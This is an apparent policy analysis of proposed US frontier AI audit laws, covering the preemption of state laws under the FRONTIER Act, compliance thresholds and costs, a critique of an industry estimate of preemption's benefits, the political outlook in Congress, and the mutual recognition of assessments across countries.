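Safety rules can go out of date. A review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants found the standards irrelevant. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider a rule, and the audit requirements in the June federal draft would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. But if legislators don't act in time, the rule lapses. The government can no longer enforce the chemical plant rules because the legal authority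 for them expired in 2023. A compulsory review every two years, with the old rule staying in force until legislators replace it, would avoid both problems.

How a rule is written also affects who can afford to follow it. Detailed instructions are easier for a small company to understand, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A rule that sets only a goal can still apply when technology changes, but companies need experts to work out how to meet it. Frontier developers have those experts, so this kind of rule suits them better than it suits a small medical practice.

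### Whether a mandate protects the largest companies

Security rules can shut small companies out of a market. According to Mitch and colleagues, many firms with fewer than 50 employees told officials or researchers that the cybersecurity rules for defence work were a significant barrier. Those firms often have no security team and must keep paying for system upgrades, regular assessments and staff training. Some give up on defence contracts.

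Thresholds in frontier AI laws are meant to avoid this. The June federal draft, much like the Illinois audit duty, covered companies that had trained a frontier model and had over $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that would qualify.

The compute threshold alone excludes most startups. Renting the 29,000 chips that could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would cost around $140 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. A company that can afford that much can also afford a $3.6 million assessment. Training will get cheaper as chips improve, so smaller companies will eventually cross the compute threshold, and the revenue threshold will matter more.

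The FRONTIER Act bases its audit thresholds on AI spending as well as revenue. The announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office includes the argument that this lets smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with red tape. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would still have to publish a report on each new model. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so extending audits to a small developer with a dangerous model would probably take an act of Congress.

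A mandate that exempts small companies gives them an advantage, since they can release a model while a larger rival waits for its assessment. But the mandate could hurt competition when a growing company crosses the threshold. If the law makes oversight a condition for operating, and established developers have long contracts with all the good assessors, the newcomer can't release its model until an assessor is free. The law could prevent this by reserving some assessors' time for new entrants or by giving them a grace period, as Illinois does.

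People who suspect that regulation protects incumbents can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law. Both companies can easily afford an audit, and they may hope the law becomes the model for a mild national standard that replaces stricter state rules.

A more favourable explanation is that careful developers want their competitors to bear the same costs. Mitch and colleagues note that companies may spend too little on security if they think their rivals are doing the same, and that common standards reduce this problem. The two companies may also know more than anyone else about how dangerous their models are.

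The Illinois law exempts nearly all startups, so it doesn't fit the claim that they want to burden startups. The suspicion that they prefer a mild law to a strict one is more plausible. Their response to California's proposal, which would let a judge stop a developer's work, will be better evidence of what they want than their support for Illinois's audits.

### The attempt to block state laws

Since 2025 the Trump administration and much of the technology industry have sought preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. Congress has twice declined to pass it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the annual defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption either (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

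President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order gave federal agencies ways to pressure states but did not repeal any state laws.

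That pressure may have worked without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and the bill failed there (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, despite having opposed the White House on AI.

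### Section 9(b) and the November revision

Congress could block state laws by statute, which the order can't do. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the official summary, the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. But a court might read "new" to mean that the clause doesn't apply to laws states had already passed.

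The July bill's narrower preemption clause won over some critics of the June draft, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework so far but harmful overall because of its preemption in *Congress Should Do Something*. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, also had concerns about the draft, but praised the July bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

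The revision that Trahan outlined on November 19 would replace Section 9(b) with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Her outline doesn't include the exact wording, so the table's last column is partly a guess.

| State measure | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's annual audit | Probably blocked | Survives only if it protects people more than the federal audits |
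| California's proposed mandatory oversight | Blocked | Probably survives |
| A state's own emergency shutdown power | Unclear, since it isn't one of the three listed areas | Probably survives |
| An audit requirement for companies that sell to the state | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| General consumer protection law | Allowed | Probably allowed |

It may be hard to tell which of two laws is more protective. Suppose federal law requires an annual audit by an assessor the developer chooses, and a state requires one every two years by an assessor the state assigns. The state's audit is more independent but less frequent. Congress could avoid years of litigation by saying whether courts should compare whole laws or individual provisions, and who first decides which law is more protective.

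A floor would also leave companies with more than one set of rules, which the industry wants to avoid. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. At a debate on December 1, he warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This concern is serious for laws that cover everyone who uses AI, but much less serious for frontier audits, which cover only a few large companies.

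Butler argued at the same debate that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states deal with matters such as children's safety and fraud. In principle, this would make frontier oversight a federal responsibility. But Fiefia says states have had to act because Congress hasn't, and he plans to reintroduce his bill. He also said Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits.

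A single federal requirement would be cheaper than separate state ones and would cover developers in every state, so it is probably the best option if it is strong. A weak federal requirement would not justify blocking state laws, especially while states are still finding out what works.

### The $600 billion estimate

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), chief economist Trevor Wagener estimates that preempting state AI laws would bring the federal government $561 billion in extra tax and save it $39 billion on contracts through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes, so it has an interest in a high figure.

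The tax estimate starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Wagener credits this entire gain to preemption, in effect assuming that AI would add nothing to the economy if states could keep regulating it. The same method gives $56 billion in tax if state laws would reduce AI's benefits by a tenth, and less than $6 billion if they would reduce them by a hundredth.

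Wagener's estimate of the saving on contracts depends on two further assumptions: that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, a figure from CCIA's own research, and that preemption would increase AI use at professional services firms by 20%. He gives no evidence for the 20% figure. He multiplies the two to get a 3% gain, which he applies to $1.3 trillion of federal contracts.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the total benefit at up to $269 billion. In the later estimate, the tax component nearly tripled because he switched to a different forecast of AI's economic effects, and the contract savings fell because he lowered the assumed productivity gain from 25% to 15%. Neither change reflected new evidence about what state laws cost.

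The estimate also has almost no bearing on frontier audits. It counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 on all subjects, and no state required audits of frontier developers until Illinois did in 2026.

### The outlook in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support an audit law. If President Trump vetoed it and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

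A veto is plausible. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws and opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The FRONTIER Act would create a new official with the power to write rules, though only for frontier AI. The July bill offered the White House and industry relief from state audit laws in return. Floor preemption removes much of that relief, which makes the bill better for states but harder to pass.

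None of the three speakers at the December debate was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law soon. Butler did not expect one within a year. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus with leaders from both parties, but incoming committee leaders are already arguing over who should handle AI.

States will probably act first. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and California's governor-elect has promised to act on mandatory oversight. If several states pass different mandates, the industry may become more willing to accept a strict federal law in exchange for a single set of rules.

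### Competition with China

Supporters of preemption often argue that regulation will help China. Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) warned Congress that fragmented rules threaten national security. Mitch and colleagues also acknowledge that strict security requirements could slow American developers while Chinese developers face no similar rules.

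*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an article published by the New York State Senate, replies that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and is catching up anyway. This fairly answers the claim that any regulation is fatal. But China's rules mostly concern the content a model produces, so they are little evidence of how much a thorough test for dangerous abilities would slow a developer.

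How much a mandate delays developers depends on the stage at which it applies. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and each new model waits 30 days for clearance. If only release has to wait and work on the next model continues, the lead in public products shrinks to seven months and stays there. If developers also have to stop training or internal use while they wait, they lose another month with each generation, and after four generations half the lead is gone. Oversight during training should therefore run alongside the work wherever possible, and training should stop only if assessors find something serious.

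Some oversight could protect the American lead. A foreign government that steals a model's weights immediately gains the benefit of years of research. Mitch and colleagues doubt that market incentives alone will make developers protect adequately against such theft. An assessor who finds a security flaw may save the developer more time than the assessment takes.

### Recognising other countries' assessments

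If the United States, the EU and the UK each required a three-week assessment, a developer that completed them one after another would wait nine weeks. If the three governments accepted one another's results, the wait could fall to about three weeks.

Test results are the easiest part to share. If a British assessor finds that a model breaks into a simulated network in 12% of attempts, American officials can use that figure and still decide for themselves how much risk is tolerable, so one country might clear the model while the other does not. Several governments could also use the same check of a laboratory's physical security, since they would all be assessing the same building.

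Judgements about whether a company's safeguards are good enough are harder to share because standards differ. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to draw on widely accepted international approaches in their safety frameworks, which might bring the standards closer. Schruers has suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization to define what an audit measures.

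Automatically recognizing foreign assessments would be risky because developers could take their models to the country with the most lenient assessors, just as they might seek out lenient assessors at home. A government should be able to recheck a sample of foreign results, see the unredacted report and stop accepting assessments from anyone whose work is poor. Secrecy would make these checks harder for some tests, since the US government uses classified benchmarks for cybersecurity and may not show them even to close allies.

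American and British government testers already examine some of the same models, so they could start by agreeing on a few tests and comparing their results. American states could do the same more easily. California's law on auditors already directs officials to accept earlier audits that meet its requirements, so a developer might need only one audit for California and Illinois if both states asked for the same evidence.
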